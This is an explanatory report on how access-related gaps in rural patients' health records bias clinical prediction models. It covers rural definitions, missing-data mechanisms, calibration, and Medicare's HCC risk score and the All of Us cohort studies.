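# Missing data in rural patient records and the risks of building clinical AI on it

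## Why rural patients' records have gaps, and how the gaps reach a model

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's chance of having or developing a condition, such as diabetes, or of an outcome, such as returning to hospital within a month of discharge. Developers often train these models on electronic health records (EHRs), in which clinics and hospitals record a patient's visits, diagnoses, tests and treatments. In the United States, nearly 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified EHR systems, according to Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues (2025), in *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records*.

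An EHR can hold only what a clinician saw, asked about or measured. A person who lives an hour from the nearest doctor, puts off visits and gets care from several unconnected systems therefore tends to have a less complete record than an equally ill person in a city. These gaps are access-related missingness, which arises when patients cannot reach, afford or obtain care and so varies with geography and access. The gaps matter for prediction because a dataset usually represents a disease that nobody looked for the same way as a disease the patient doesn't have.

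### What counts as rural

The size of any rural disadvantage depends partly on who counts as rural, and US government agencies define the term differently. The Census Bureau counts a densely built area as urban if it has at least 2,000 homes or 5,000 residents, and everywhere else as rural. The Office of Management and Budget classifies whole counties. A county is metropolitan if it contains an urban area of 50,000 people or more, if at least a quarter of its workers commute to such a county, or if at least a quarter of its jobs go to people commuting from one. All other counties are nonmetropolitan. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural Classifications* gives 66.3 million rural residents in 2020 under the Census rule and 46 million under the county rule. The two groups only partly overlap, since some 56% of the Census Bureau's rural residents live in metropolitan counties and 36% of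 nonmetropolitan residents live in urban areas.

Health researchers often use a finer version of the county rule, the Rural-Urban Continuum Codes, which sort every county by size and closeness to a metropolitan area. Codes 4 to 9 are nonmetropolitan.

| Code | Type of county |
|---|---|
| 1 | In a metropolitan area of 1 million people or more |
| 2 | In a metropolitan area of 250,000 to 1 million |
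| 3 | In a metropolitan area of fewer than 250,000 |
| 4 | Urban population of 20,000 or more, next to a metropolitan area |
| 5 | Urban population of 20,000 or more, not next to one |
| 6 | Urban population of 5,000 to 19,999, next to a metropolitan area |
| 7 | Urban population of 5,000 to 19,999, not next to one |
| 8 | Urban population under 5,000 or none, next to a metropolitan area |
| 9 | Urban population under 5,000 or none, not next to one |

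But counties can be very large. San Bernardino County in California includes part of the Los Angeles urban area as well as a good deal of empty country. The Federal Office of Rural Health Policy, which runs rural health grants, therefore starts with the nonmetropolitan counties and adds the rural parts of metropolitan ones. *Federal Rural Definitions* (Heppner and Stuhlsatz, 2026) lists the additions. Outlying metropolitan counties qualify if none of their residents live in an urban area of 50,000 or more people. So do census tracts (small areas within a county) that score 4 to 10 on the Rural-Urban Commuting Area scale, which grades tracts by density, urbanization and daily commuting. Tracts that score 2 or 3 qualify if they cover at least 400 square miles and have no more than 35 people per square mile, or if they cover at least 20 square miles and have the most rugged roads. The office's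 parent agency, HRSA, added the rule on roads in November 2024 (HRSA, 2024). The whole definition covers 64.5 million people, or 19.3% of the population, and 87.7% of the land.

The choice among these rules can change a sample substantially. Two recent papers draw on the same American Hospital Association survey of information technology. *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records* (Anzalone, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classified hospitals by commuting code and counted 46% of the 2023 respondents as rural. *Revisiting the rural and urban divide in hospital health information technology adoption* (Yan, Maguire and Chen, 2025) counted about 20%. Much of the difference arises because Yan and colleagues put "micropolitan" hospitals, those in counties around towns of 10,000 to 49,999 people, in a separate category.

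A rural label may also reflect a payment category. RAND's *Getting Rural Right* (2026) cites a finding that more than 400 urban hospitals have obtained "administratively rural" status and now hold 61% of all rural-designated beds. A developer who selected rural patients by that label would draw heavily on city hospitals.

Labels also change over time. When a rural county grows, it is often reclassified as urban and drops out of the rural data, leaving behind the places that did not grow. RAND reports that researchers call this "reclassification bias", and it would make rural decline look deeper than it is. The latest changes, in 2023, were nearly balanced, though. USDA Economic Research Service reports that 72 counties with 2.3 million people became metropolitan while 52 counties with 2.1 million became nonmetropolitan, the smallest net loss for any decade since 1950. That year, the minimum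 size of an urban area in the continuum codes also rose from 2,500 to 5,000 people, which makes the codes harder to compare across decades, according to USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural-Urban Continuum Codes*.

*Conceptualizing rurality* examined death rates from 1968 to 2020 and found a consistent rural disadvantage under every classification it tried, so the disadvantage is not an artefact of definition. Differences in access to care depend more on the definition. In a Pennsylvania sample, *Rural/Urban differences in uptake of preventive healthcare services* found that rural participants generally had equal or better access, except under a census-tract measure, which often showed worse access. Most of those differences were not statistically significant, and the rural participants were unusually well off, so the result is weak evidence about rural people in general. It does show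 that the direction of a modest gap in care can depend on how rurality is defined. The review *Rural-Urban Disparities in Colorectal Cancer Screening, Diagnosis, Treatment, and Survivorship Care* could combine the results of its studies only to a limited degree because they used so many definitions.

### From symptom to record

Ruth, an invented patient, is 58 and lives in a nonmetropolitan county. She has type 2 diabetes but does not know it. She has been tired and thirsty for some weeks.

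Ruth's county has no primary care physician. There are 199 such rural counties, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *The State of Rural Primary Care in the United States*, and 45% of rural counties have five or fewer. In 2023 the federal government designated all or part of 92% of rural counties and 83% of other counties as short of primary care, so the designation alone does little to distinguish rural counties from the rest. A more direct comparison is the number of clinicians per head, which Huffstetler, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Distance in Rural Primary Care*, found to be 15% higher in cities and their suburbs than in rural communities. While Ruth has no clinician, her symptoms don't enter any record.

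Ruth finds a clinic in the next county but puts off going. The Commonwealth Fund reports that only four in ten working-age rural adults can get an appointment the same day or the next, and that about one in four rural adults had skipped a needed visit because of its cost. Others go to an emergency department instead. Lack of transport also delays care, especially for people with disabilities. *Barriers to health care among rural adults by disability status* found that 8.7% of rural adults with disabilities had delayed care for this reason, compared with 3.2% of those without. Distance alone may deter fewer people than expected. In *Willingness of Older Adults to Travel for Medical Care*, Burke, Ozawa and colleagues (2026) asked 2,650 people aged 65 and over how long they would travel before delaying or forgoing care, and the median answer for primary care was 68 minutes. But making that drive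 while ill is harder than agreeing to it in a survey, and half of the respondents gave a shorter time. Ruth waits five months, and she counts as a person without diabetes in any dataset that ends during that time.

At the clinic, a nurse practitioner treats her for a urinary infection. Nobody measures her blood sugar, because the clinic sends out blood samples only two mornings a week and this is not one of them. The best recent comparison of what rural and urban sites can offer covers hospital services, not blood tests. Yan and colleagues found that 29% of rural hospitals had telehealth for stroke care, compared with 58% of metropolitan ones, and that 7% monitored patients remotely after discharge, compared with 23%. The two groups were level on ordinary telehealth consultations. These figures are evidence of a rural gap in specialised services, but they only suggest one in laboratory testing.

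Two months later Ruth's vision blurs. She drives past the local hospital to a larger one in the city, where a doctor diagnoses diabetes. Many rural patients make similar trips. *Determinants of Rural Hospital Closures or Conversions in the United States* (Volkov, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 30% of adults in eight states had bypassed their local rural hospital. Ruth's diagnosis is now in the city hospital's EHR, while the clinic's EHR still shows a urinary infection. This is record fragmentation, in which a patient's history is split across several health systems and none of them has all of it.

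Electronic exchange between systems could close that gap, but it works less well where Ruth lives. In the survey that Yan and colleagues analysed, 64% of rural hospitals had electronic access to patient data from outside providers, compared with 84% of metropolitan hospitals. Counting micropolitan hospitals, at 75%, as rural would raise the rural figure to about 69% and cut the difference from 20 points to 15. In *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, rural physicians had 37% lower odds than others of reporting an ideal experience with outside medication data, but were no less likely to report one with notes from independent practices.

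The following year the local hospital closes, and ten years of Ruth's earlier results become harder to get. Volkov and colleagues report that 8% of rural hospitals have closed or stopped inpatient care since 2010, compared with 3.5% of urban ones. *Rural Hospital Closures*, kept by the Sheps Center at the University of North Carolina, lists 154 since 2010, of which 86 closed completely. That count leaves out hospitals that became "rural emergency hospitals", a newer category without inpatient care. CHQPR's *Rural Hospitals at Risk of Closing* counts another 44 that had dropped inpatient care to join that category since the start of 2023. Unless someone transfers the old files, Ruth's history in her next hospital's EHR begins on the day she registers there.

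These figures come from separate surveys that define rural differently. The Commonwealth Fund itself uses two definitions, the federal rural health office's for its survey answers and the county codes for its counts of physicians. Multiplying the percentages would not give the share of patients who lose data at every step, because the same people probably face several of the obstacles.

### Visible and invisible gaps

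Ruth's record at the clinic has an empty field where a blood sugar result would go. An analyst can see and count gaps like this one. Gurupur and colleagues report that in some settings, 30–40% of variables lack more than half of their expected values.

Her missing diagnosis leaves no blank in the record, because a list of diagnoses contains only the diseases that clinicians found. When an analyst turns the list into a table for training, a patient with a diabetes code usually gets a 1 and everyone else gets a 0. The zeros then include both people whose tests came back normal and people like Ruth, and the column has nothing to tell them apart.

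Standard measures of completeness can miss this second kind of gap. Gurupur and colleagues cite a definition from the IEEE, an engineering standards body, under which a record is incomplete when it lacks a required element that should exist for a patient encounter. A visit that never took place has no required elements, so it can't make a record incomplete. Their paper also describes a Record Strength Score, the number of required elements present divided by the number required. If the requirements cover only visits that happened, a patient who came once in five years and had all ten items filled in scores 1.0, higher than the 0.9 for a patient with twenty visits and 180 of 200 items filled in.

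### Three mechanisms of missingness

Statisticians classify missing data by what the missingness depends on, using Donald Rubin's taxonomy. In the notation of Gurupur and colleagues, *M* equals 1 when a value is missing, *X* is everything observed about the patient, and *Y* is the unobserved value, here Ruth's blood sugar.

Data are **missing completely at random** when P(*M* | *X*, *Y*) = P(*M*), meaning the chance of a gap is the same for everyone. For example, a courier might drop a box of samples from a rural clinic and break some of the tubes, with no connection to which patients they came from. The clinic has less data, but the remaining results still represent its patients fairly.

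Data are **missing at random** when P(*M* | *X*, *Y*) = P(*M* | *X*). The name is confusing because the chance of a gap can vary, as long as recorded facts explain any link between the gap and the missing value. Suppose that patients who live farther from the clinic skip the blood test more often, and that the EHR holds their addresses. Among patients who live equally far away and match on everything else on record, the tested can stand in for the untested if both groups have the same distribution of blood sugar.

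Data are **missing not at random** when P(*M* | *X*, *Y*) ≠ P(*M* | *X*), meaning that whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. For example, two women may have the same age, insurance and distance from the clinic, but one can't afford petrol or much fresh food, and the EHR records neither fact. She has higher blood sugar and misses the test. Across many such patients, the missing values are higher on average than the recorded ones, and adjusting for age, distance or insurance doesn't remove the difference. The bias can also go the other way if people with normal blood sugar feel well and stay at home.

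An analyst can often rule out that data are missing completely at random by comparing patients who have a result with those who do not. Gurupur and colleagues propose using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between two cumulative distributions, to distinguish systematic from random gaps. No test of the dataset alone can show whether the gaps are missing at random or not at random, because the answer depends on the missing values themselves. They therefore combine the statistics with expert judgment, which for rural records has to include knowing who could get to the clinic. This judgment matters because common methods of imputation (filling in missing values with estimates) assume that data are missing at random.

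Missing data can also be useful to a model. Clinicians order tests for patients who worry them, so whether a test was done carries information about the patient. This is called informative missingness, and what a missing result means depends on the clinic. An empty blood sugar field in a city clinic with a laboratory downstairs often means that the doctor saw no reason to check, while in Ruth's clinic it may mean that the patient came on a morning when the test wasn't available.

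### Predictors and labels

Gaps reach a model in two ways. The first is through its predictors, the facts about a patient that it uses to calculate risk. Many models use counts of past visits, earlier diagnoses or test results. Ruth looks healthy on all of these because her record shows few visits, few diagnoses and no abnormal results. If most of the training patients live in cities, where a short record more often belongs to a healthy person, the model will associate short records with low risk and assign Ruth a low risk too.

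The other route is through the label, the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict. The developer wants to predict diabetes, but the dataset records only diagnoses of it. Ruth has no diagnosis, so her entry is 0, and training pushes the model towards predicting a low risk for anyone who resembles her. Better predictors do not fix this, because even a model with perfect information about her symptoms would correctly predict that people in her position seldom receive a diagnosis. The problem grows when the developer chooses a proxy target, a convenient outcome such as spending in place of illness.

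The two errors also make each other harder to detect. Ruth's missed visits caused both the gaps in her predictors and her false 0, so her low predicted risk matches the recorded outcome of "no diabetes", and the evaluation scores the prediction as a good one.

### Measuring a model's performance

Later judgments about particular models use four measures. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUC, or C-statistic, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags at a given threshold.

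Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. Analysts often fit a line relating observed to predicted risk, and perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. A simpler check is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of outcomes that occurred divided by the sum of the predicted risks. A ratio above 1 means the model predicted too few outcomes.

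A model can have a respectable AUC even when its predicted risks are half what they should be. For example, if four patients have predicted risks of 80%, 60%, 50% and 10%, and the first and third develop the disease, the predictions sum to 2.0 cases and 2 occurred, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1. The sick patient has the higher predicted risk in three of the four possible pairs of a sick and a well patient, so the AUC is 0.75. With a threshold of 55%, the model flags one of the two sick patients, a sensitivity of 50%. Halving every prediction leaves the AUC at 0.75 because the patients' order doesn't change. But the expected number of cases falls to 1.0, the ratio rises to 2, and sensitivity drops to zero because no patient reaches the threshold.

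In practice, all of these measures compare predictions with recorded outcomes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 urban patients and 100 of 1,000 rural patients have new diabetes. Clinicians diagnose 80 of the urban cases and 60 of the rural ones, and nobody receives a false diagnosis. A developer trains a model on the recorded diagnoses, and its predictions match them exactly on average.

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
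| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True new cases of diabetes | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 80 | 60 |
| Average predicted risk | 8% | 6% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, recorded diagnoses | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, true cases | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Understatement of true risk | 20% | 40% |

The model looks well calibrated in both groups when checked against the recorded diagnoses. But the true rate is 10% in both groups, and the model understates risk by a fifth for urban patients and by two fifths for rural patients. Rural patients so appear to need less attention than urban ones, even though the two groups are equally ill.

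A routine fairness check could make a model underestimate rural risk even more. Suppose a second model has no information about where patients live and predicts an average risk of 7% for both groups. Based on recorded diagnoses, its observed-to-expected ratio is 1.14 for urban patients (80 over 70) and 0.86 for rural patients (60 over 70), so it seems to overstate rural risk. The standard remedy is recalibration, which adjusts predicted risks to match the rates seen in a given population. Here it would lower the rural average from 7% to 6%, further from the true 10%. To discover the mistake, the developer would need an outcome that does not depend on ordinary access to care, such as the results of blood tests on a random sample from each group.

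## Missing diagnoses in Medicare's risk score

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, uses the Hierarchical Condition Category (HCC) score to predict how much a person's care will cost next year. The score is based on age, sex and the diagnoses that clinicians recorded this year, so an unrecorded disease adds nothing to it. Medicare also learns of nearly every member's death, whether or not that person could reach a doctor, so researchers can check the score against deaths.

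### From diagnosis codes to a score

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare and builds the score. CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024) describes the current version, which sorts a standard list of about 74,000 diagnosis codes into some 1,700 diagnostic groups and then into 266 condition categories. Related categories form a hierarchy in which only the most severe one counts, so if a patient has both a heart attack and unstable angina, only the heart attack counts. Only 115 of the categories affect payment, and those that don't include coughs and sprains.

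CMS then estimates how much each category adds to the next year's spending, using data on people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. It divides each dollar amount by the average predicted spending, $10,402.85, to get a weight. A person's score is the sum of the weights for their age, sex and conditions, plus extra weights for certain pairs of diseases. People living at home also get an extra weight if they have five or more payment conditions. An average person scores 1.0. The weights differ by disability status and eligibility for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

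Frank, an invented patient, is 74, lives at home, and has Medicare and full Medicaid benefits. He has diabetes with complications, heart failure and a recent heart attack. The weights below come from a worked example in the CMS report.

| | All three diseases coded | Heart failure not coded |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.186 | 0.186 |
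| Heart attack | 0.493 | 0.493 |
| Heart failure | 0.406 | 0 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.183 | 0 |
| **Score** | **1.894** | **1.305** |
| **Predicted spending** | **$19,703** | **$13,578** |

When the code is missing, Frank's score loses the weight for that diagnosis and the extra weight for having diabetes and heart failure together. His score falls by 31% and his predicted spending by $6,125.

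A diagnosis code could easily go missing. A diagnosis counts only if it comes from a hospital or an accepted clinician, results from a face-to-face visit and appears in the medical record. The model also uses one year of diagnoses at a time, so a lifelong disease drops out of the score if no clinician codes it that year. Video consultations count as face-to-face, but telephone calls will not count from 2027, under CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026). CMS expects the exclusion not to change average payments, but a national average could hide a loss where poor internet service makes the telephone the only option.

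The score's largest use is in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover Medicare members for a fixed monthly payment. The program had about 34.9 million members in 2025 and will cost a projected $615 billion in 2026, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The government sets each payment by multiplying a base rate by the member's score. *Medicare Advantage (MA)* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, uses a base rate of $1,200 a month in an example. At that rate, Frank's insurer would get about $2,273 a month with the heart failure code and $1,566 without it.

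Two further adjustments reduce both amounts but don't change the 31% difference between them. In 2027 CMS will divide scores under the current model by 1.079 to offset changes in the population and in coding since it set the weights. It will also cut Medicare Advantage scores by 5.9%, because private insurers tend to record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does for similar people.

Medicare also uses HCC scores in the Shared Savings Program, which rewards groups of doctors and hospitals, called accountable care organizations, for keeping their patients' spending below a target. CMS (2024) publishes county data for those targets, including average scores and average spending.

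### Spending as a proxy for illness

CMS trains the score on spending because it wants to pay insurers roughly what their members will cost. When people read the score as a measure of illness, they are using spending as a proxy for illness, which works badly for anyone who gets less care than their illness requires.

The best-known demonstration of this problem is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of a commercial algorithm that health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs, and patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of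 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. The researchers estimated that closing this gap in health between patients with equal scores would raise the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

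The researchers then trained new models on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's developer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that a target combining health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. In the month the paper came out, New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm. In 2022, California's attorney general asked 30 hospital chief executives for information about the algorithms their hospitals used.

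### Lower scores and higher mortality in rural areas

The NC Rural Health Research Program's *CMS Hierarchical Condition Category (HCC) 2014 Risk Scores Are Lower for Rural* found that average scores fell as counties became more rural, although earlier research had suggested that rural members were sicker. This mismatch gave rural researchers their own reason to doubt that scores built on spending measure illness.

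*Are HCC Risk Scores a Reliable Health Status Indicator* (Holden, Knudson and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in data from 2019 and 2021. Among people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), the average score was 2.056 in urban counties and 1.743 in the most isolated rural ones. For diabetes, the averages were 1.743 and 1.567. Scores for depression and high blood pressure were also lower in the most isolated counties. If these scores measured health accurately, the healthiest patients would live in the most remote counties, where death rates have been highest for 30 years.

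The comparison is limited because Holden and colleagues took the death rates from other research on the general population, so the rates and the risk scores don't describe the same patients. The rural patients with COPD were also more than a year younger on average, which may explain a little of the gap in scores. But a separate frailty index averaged 0.20 for COPD patients in every type of county. By that measure, rural patients were as frail as urban ones, though the index also relies on insurance claims.

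Holden and colleagues suggest that rural patients see fewer specialists and so receive fewer diagnosis codes. The North Carolina researchers found differences in the use of outpatient and office-based care, and could not rule out differences in coding. Doctors in traditional Medicare often have little reason to code thoroughly, because Medicare pays many of them for the services they provide rather than the diagnoses they list.

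### Testing the codes against deaths

Parikh, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score*, compared predictions with deaths in the same people. Their sample had 4,170,277 members of traditional Medicare, 874,847 of them in nonmetropolitan counties. They used diagnoses from 2018 to predict spending and deaths in 2019, and left out people with kidney failure, who have a separate CMS score. They estimate that HCC scores and categories affect payments or quality measures for at least 65 million Americans.

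The researchers predicted spending with CMS's published weights for version 24 of the score, which has 86 payment categories. They predicted deaths with a new model that used the same ages, sexes and categories. They trained the new model on 60% of the sample and tested it on the other 40%. Medicare does not use this model to set payments.

In 2019, 4.25% of the rural members died, compared with 3.80% of the urban members. Rural deaths were 1.17 times what the mortality model predicted from members' age, sex and codes, and urban deaths were 0.96 times. The urban figure is close to 1 partly because the researchers fitted the model to everyone together and 79% of the sample was urban, so the difference between the two figures is more informative.

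| Group | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Printed ratio | Observed divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, no Medicaid | 3.41% | 3.69% | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| Urban, no Medicaid | 3.61% | 3.50% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Rural, with Medicaid | 5.53% | 6.73% | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Urban, with Medicaid | 5.96% | 5.59% | 0.94 | 0.94 |

For people without Medicaid, the ratios printed in the paper do not match the rates beside them. The printed ratios may be averages of the ratios in each risk band, which can differ from one average rate divided by another. The overall rural figure is printed as 1.17, but combining the two rural groups in proportion to their size gives about 1.12. All of these figures show more rural deaths than predicted, but the size of the excess is uncertain.

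The excess was clearest among people in the top half of predicted spending. In that half, the rural death rate exceeded the prediction by 0.72 percentage points for people without Medicaid (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 1.35) and by 2.34 points for those with it (0.73 to 3.94). The intervals for both urban groups included zero.

For spending, the rural error ran in the opposite direction. Predicted spending for people without Medicaid averaged $8,112, 2% more than the observed average of $7,924. In the top half of predicted spending, the predicted average was $12,200, 3% more than the observed $11,866. For people with Medicaid, the predicted average was $12,810, 10% more than the observed $11,599.

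The 2% and 10% results almost certainly describe rural members only, although the paper attributes them to the "overall sample". The method makes average predicted spending equal average observed spending across everyone with the same Medicaid status, so neither group as a whole could show such a gap. The observed amounts also fit rural members. Weighted by the sizes of the two rural groups, they average about $8,570, close to the rural mean of $8,641 and well below the full sample's $9,060. The paper also reports that rural spending is 5.8% below the overall mean, but it is actually 5.8% below the urban mean of $9,171.

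These results may not hold for Medicare's current version of the score. CMS has replaced version 24 with version 28, which has more payment categories but counts about a fifth fewer diagnosis codes. CMS set the new weights using 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending, the same years as the study, and will keep them for 2027 after dropping a plan to update them. In its published accuracy checks, CMS groups people by predicted cost, disease and number of conditions, but not by whether they live in a rural area.

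### How predicted spending can be too high and predicted deaths too low

Spending depends on how ill people are, how much care they get, and what that care costs. Suppose Frank's heart failure is uncoded, the nearest cardiologist is three hours away, and his care next year costs $12,000. The score predicts $13,578, which is too high even though it leaves out a disease that makes him more likely to die. Adding the missing code would raise the prediction to $19,703 and increase the error from $1,578 to $7,703.

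Lower rural prices explain part of the overprediction. When Parikh and colleagues retrained the spending model with standard prices for every service, the error shrank but did not disappear. *Medicare Fee-for-Service Health Care Expenditures* (Hung, Giannouchos and colleagues, 2026) also found lower rural spending from 2009 to 2019 with standardized prices, which suggests that rural members received fewer or less intensive services. Deaths during the year are an unlikely explanation, because Parikh and colleagues scaled up the spending of people who died to a full twelve months.

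The extra deaths are harder to explain. Some rural members may have had diseases that nobody coded. Others may have had the right codes but worse treatment, such as an hour's wait for an ambulance after a heart attack. Some may have had a disease that was more advanced than its code indicates. The study cannot separate these explanations, because it measures illness only through the codes and does not measure the quality of treatment.

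Parikh and colleagues favour missing codes as a partial explanation because rural members had fewer coded conditions than urban members with similar predicted spending. But that pattern could occur even if clinicians had coded every disease. Predicted spending is a sum of weights, so a person who reaches the same total with fewer conditions must have costlier ones or a higher weight for age and sex. Stronger evidence would come from a source outside the claims, such as patients' own reports of their diagnoses.

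### Whether Medicare underpays for rural patients

The researchers argue that the score leaves rural care underfunded. In an article by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Linn said that the problem "translates directly into reduced payments to rural providers". But the study did not calculate payments, and its spending results do not support such a direct link.

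In traditional Medicare, Frank's score does not change the fee a doctor gets for seeing him. A low score matters more in Medicare Advantage, where the money goes to an insurer. Insurers profit from members who cost less than their scores predict, so rural members look attractive. MedPAC uses the term "favorable selection" for the tendency of people who cost less than predicted to join Medicare Advantage, and projects that it will add $57 billion to payments in 2026. That figure covers all members, and MedPAC does not attribute it to rural ones. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that rural members may be more profitable for insurers, and that insurers could use the extra money to meet those members' greater needs. But nothing in the score requires an insurer to pass a gain on to a rural clinic.

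The base rate complicates the argument further. Each county has its own maximum rate, which depends on past spending in traditional Medicare. According to *Potential Swings in County Level Benchmarks* (2026), a paper by the actuarial consultancy Wakely, CMS divides a county's spending index by its average risk score. Under-coding across a whole county therefore tends to raise its base rate.

For example, suppose people in a rural county are as ill as the national average but their care costs 90% as much. If clinicians code every disease, the county's average score is 1.0, and its base rate and average payment are both 90% of the national figure. If clinicians miss enough diagnoses to lower the average score to 0.9, the base rate rises to 100% (90% divided by 0.9), and the average payment is still 90% (100% times 0.9). The missing codes don't change the average payment, but an insurer would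 still lose money on a member like Frank, whose record is less complete than his neighbours'.

The same calculation weakens the case that insurers are overpaid for rural members. Parikh and colleagues converted scores into dollars using average spending for everyone with the same Medicaid status, wherever they lived. Actual base rates are already lower in many places where care has cost less, so the 10% overprediction would not result in a 10% overpayment.

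In this example, payments are low because past spending was low. If people in the county spent little because they could not get care, that shortage also lowers the payments. Federal law offsets some of this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law sets maximum rates at 115% of local spending in the quarter of counties with the lowest spending and at 95% in the quarter with the highest, though a separate cap limits the rates in some counties. The claim of underpayment is plausible if payments should reflect how much care people need, but it does not follow if they are only meant to cover what people are likely to spend.

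If a quality rating system used HCC codes to calculate expected deaths, rural hospitals whose patients were sicker than the codes showed could appear to provide worse care than they did. But if poor care caused some of the extra deaths, raising the expected number for every rural hospital would hide that.

### Choosing a better target

Some natural fixes would make the problem worse as long as the model is trained to predict spending. Parikh and colleagues suggest adding geographic or social factors to the model, or letting the weight of each disease vary with rurality. But rural members spend less than the score predicts, so adding this information to a model trained on spending would lower their scores. Recalibrating a diabetes model to incomplete diagnoses causes the same problem. Parikh and colleagues cite a study of Medicare Advantage members in which adding factors such as food insecurity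 and unreliable transport lowered predicted spending and did not make payments fairer to rural members.

Medicare records deaths almost completely, but they are a narrow measure of need, since arthritis and depression can require years of care without being fatal. Deaths also reflect the quality of treatment, not only the severity of illness. Training the weights on deaths instead of spending would not be enough either, because new weights can't make up for a disease that is missing from the record. Parikh and colleagues blame the poor mortality predictions on the weights that CMS trained on spending, not on the condition categories. Yet their own model, which they trained on deaths, still predicted too few deaths in rural areas.

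The number of chronic conditions worked well for Obermeyer and colleagues, but it has a different weakness in rural areas because it includes only diagnosed conditions. Parikh and colleagues also propose collecting diagnoses through surveys or health questionnaires that reach people whether or not they use care, then using the results to estimate what is missing from the claims. This would be expensive, but it would address the missing diagnoses directly. It would also raise predicted spending for rural members, which is already too high, so CMS would have to decide whether to pay for the care they need or only for the care they already get.

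## Delayed care and incomplete records in the All of Us cohort

Medicare claims contain only the diagnoses that someone coded, so they cannot show which ones are missing. Asking patients is one way to find out. The National Institutes of Health does this through its All of Us Research Program, which aims to gather health data from at least a million Americans. Volunteers answer surveys about their illnesses and access to care, and many also share their EHRs.

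*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared the two sources for 134,513 participants. *Nature Health* published a version in 2026 as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*, but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint.

The researchers grouped people by what they said about their care in the previous year. The 62,454 who reported no trouble affording or getting care had what the preprint calls "standard care". Another 57,654 had "cost-constrained care", meaning they worried about paying for care or had trouble doing so, and 46,582 had "delayed care", for reasons such as transport, childcare or work. About 32,200 people had both problems and count in both groups, so the results for cost and delay are not independent.

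### Conditions missing from the record

For each of 37 conditions, Zink and colleagues calculated what share of the people who reported a history of it had no matching diagnosis anywhere in their EHR. For 29 of the conditions, this share was significantly higher among people with cost-constrained or delayed care than among people with standard care. It was 47% compared with 41% for high blood pressure, and 64% compared with 60% for depression.

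Poor access therefore adds a few percentage points to a gap that is already very large. Much of the rest probably comes from the way All of Us collects records. It usually gets a participant's EHR from the organization where that person enrolled, so care received elsewhere is often absent. Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*, matched 246,128 participants to their insurance claims for 2011 to 2021 and counted diagnoses, procedures and drugs month by month. About 59% of this activity fell in months when only one of the two sources recorded any for that person. Depression records are also incomplete because some institutions never sent the program their mental health visits, according to *Using large biobanks for psychiatric genomic research*.

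The preprint also reports that people with low access had 2.0 missing diagnoses on average, compared with 1.7 for the others. But people with low access also reported more illness. After adjustment for age, they had higher rates of 14 of the 15 most common conditions, so more diagnoses could be missing from their records. A regression estimated the effect of low access at only 1 percentage point, or 2 points using just the last year of records. That model seems to include people who did not report the condition. They rarely have a diagnosis that could be missing, so including them would make the average effect look small.

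Age could explain part of the difference. People with standard care were 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for those with cost-constrained care and 47 for those with delayed care. Younger adults may have shorter records for reasons unrelated to access, and the tests for the 37 conditions did not adjust for age. The preprint's list of definitions also mismatches two conditions, pairing diagnosis codes for osteoarthritis with a survey question about osteoporosis, and codes for ovarian cancer with a question about polycystic ovary syndrome. These may be errors only in the table, but if the analysis used the same pairs, two of the 37 comparisons are of little use.

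### How far to trust self-reports

Zink and colleagues assumed that patients' survey answers were correct, so they counted any reported condition without a diagnosis in the EHR as an EHR error. But survey answers can also be wrong. In the same data, aortic aneurysm and drug use disorder appeared more often in EHRs than in survey answers, perhaps because patients did not know the medical term or did not want to disclose the condition. *Prevalence of Risk Factors and Established Cardiovascular Disease Among All of Us* found higher rates in the program's EHRs than in its surveys for most heart and metabolic conditions, particularly heart attack, coronary artery disease and chronic kidney disease.

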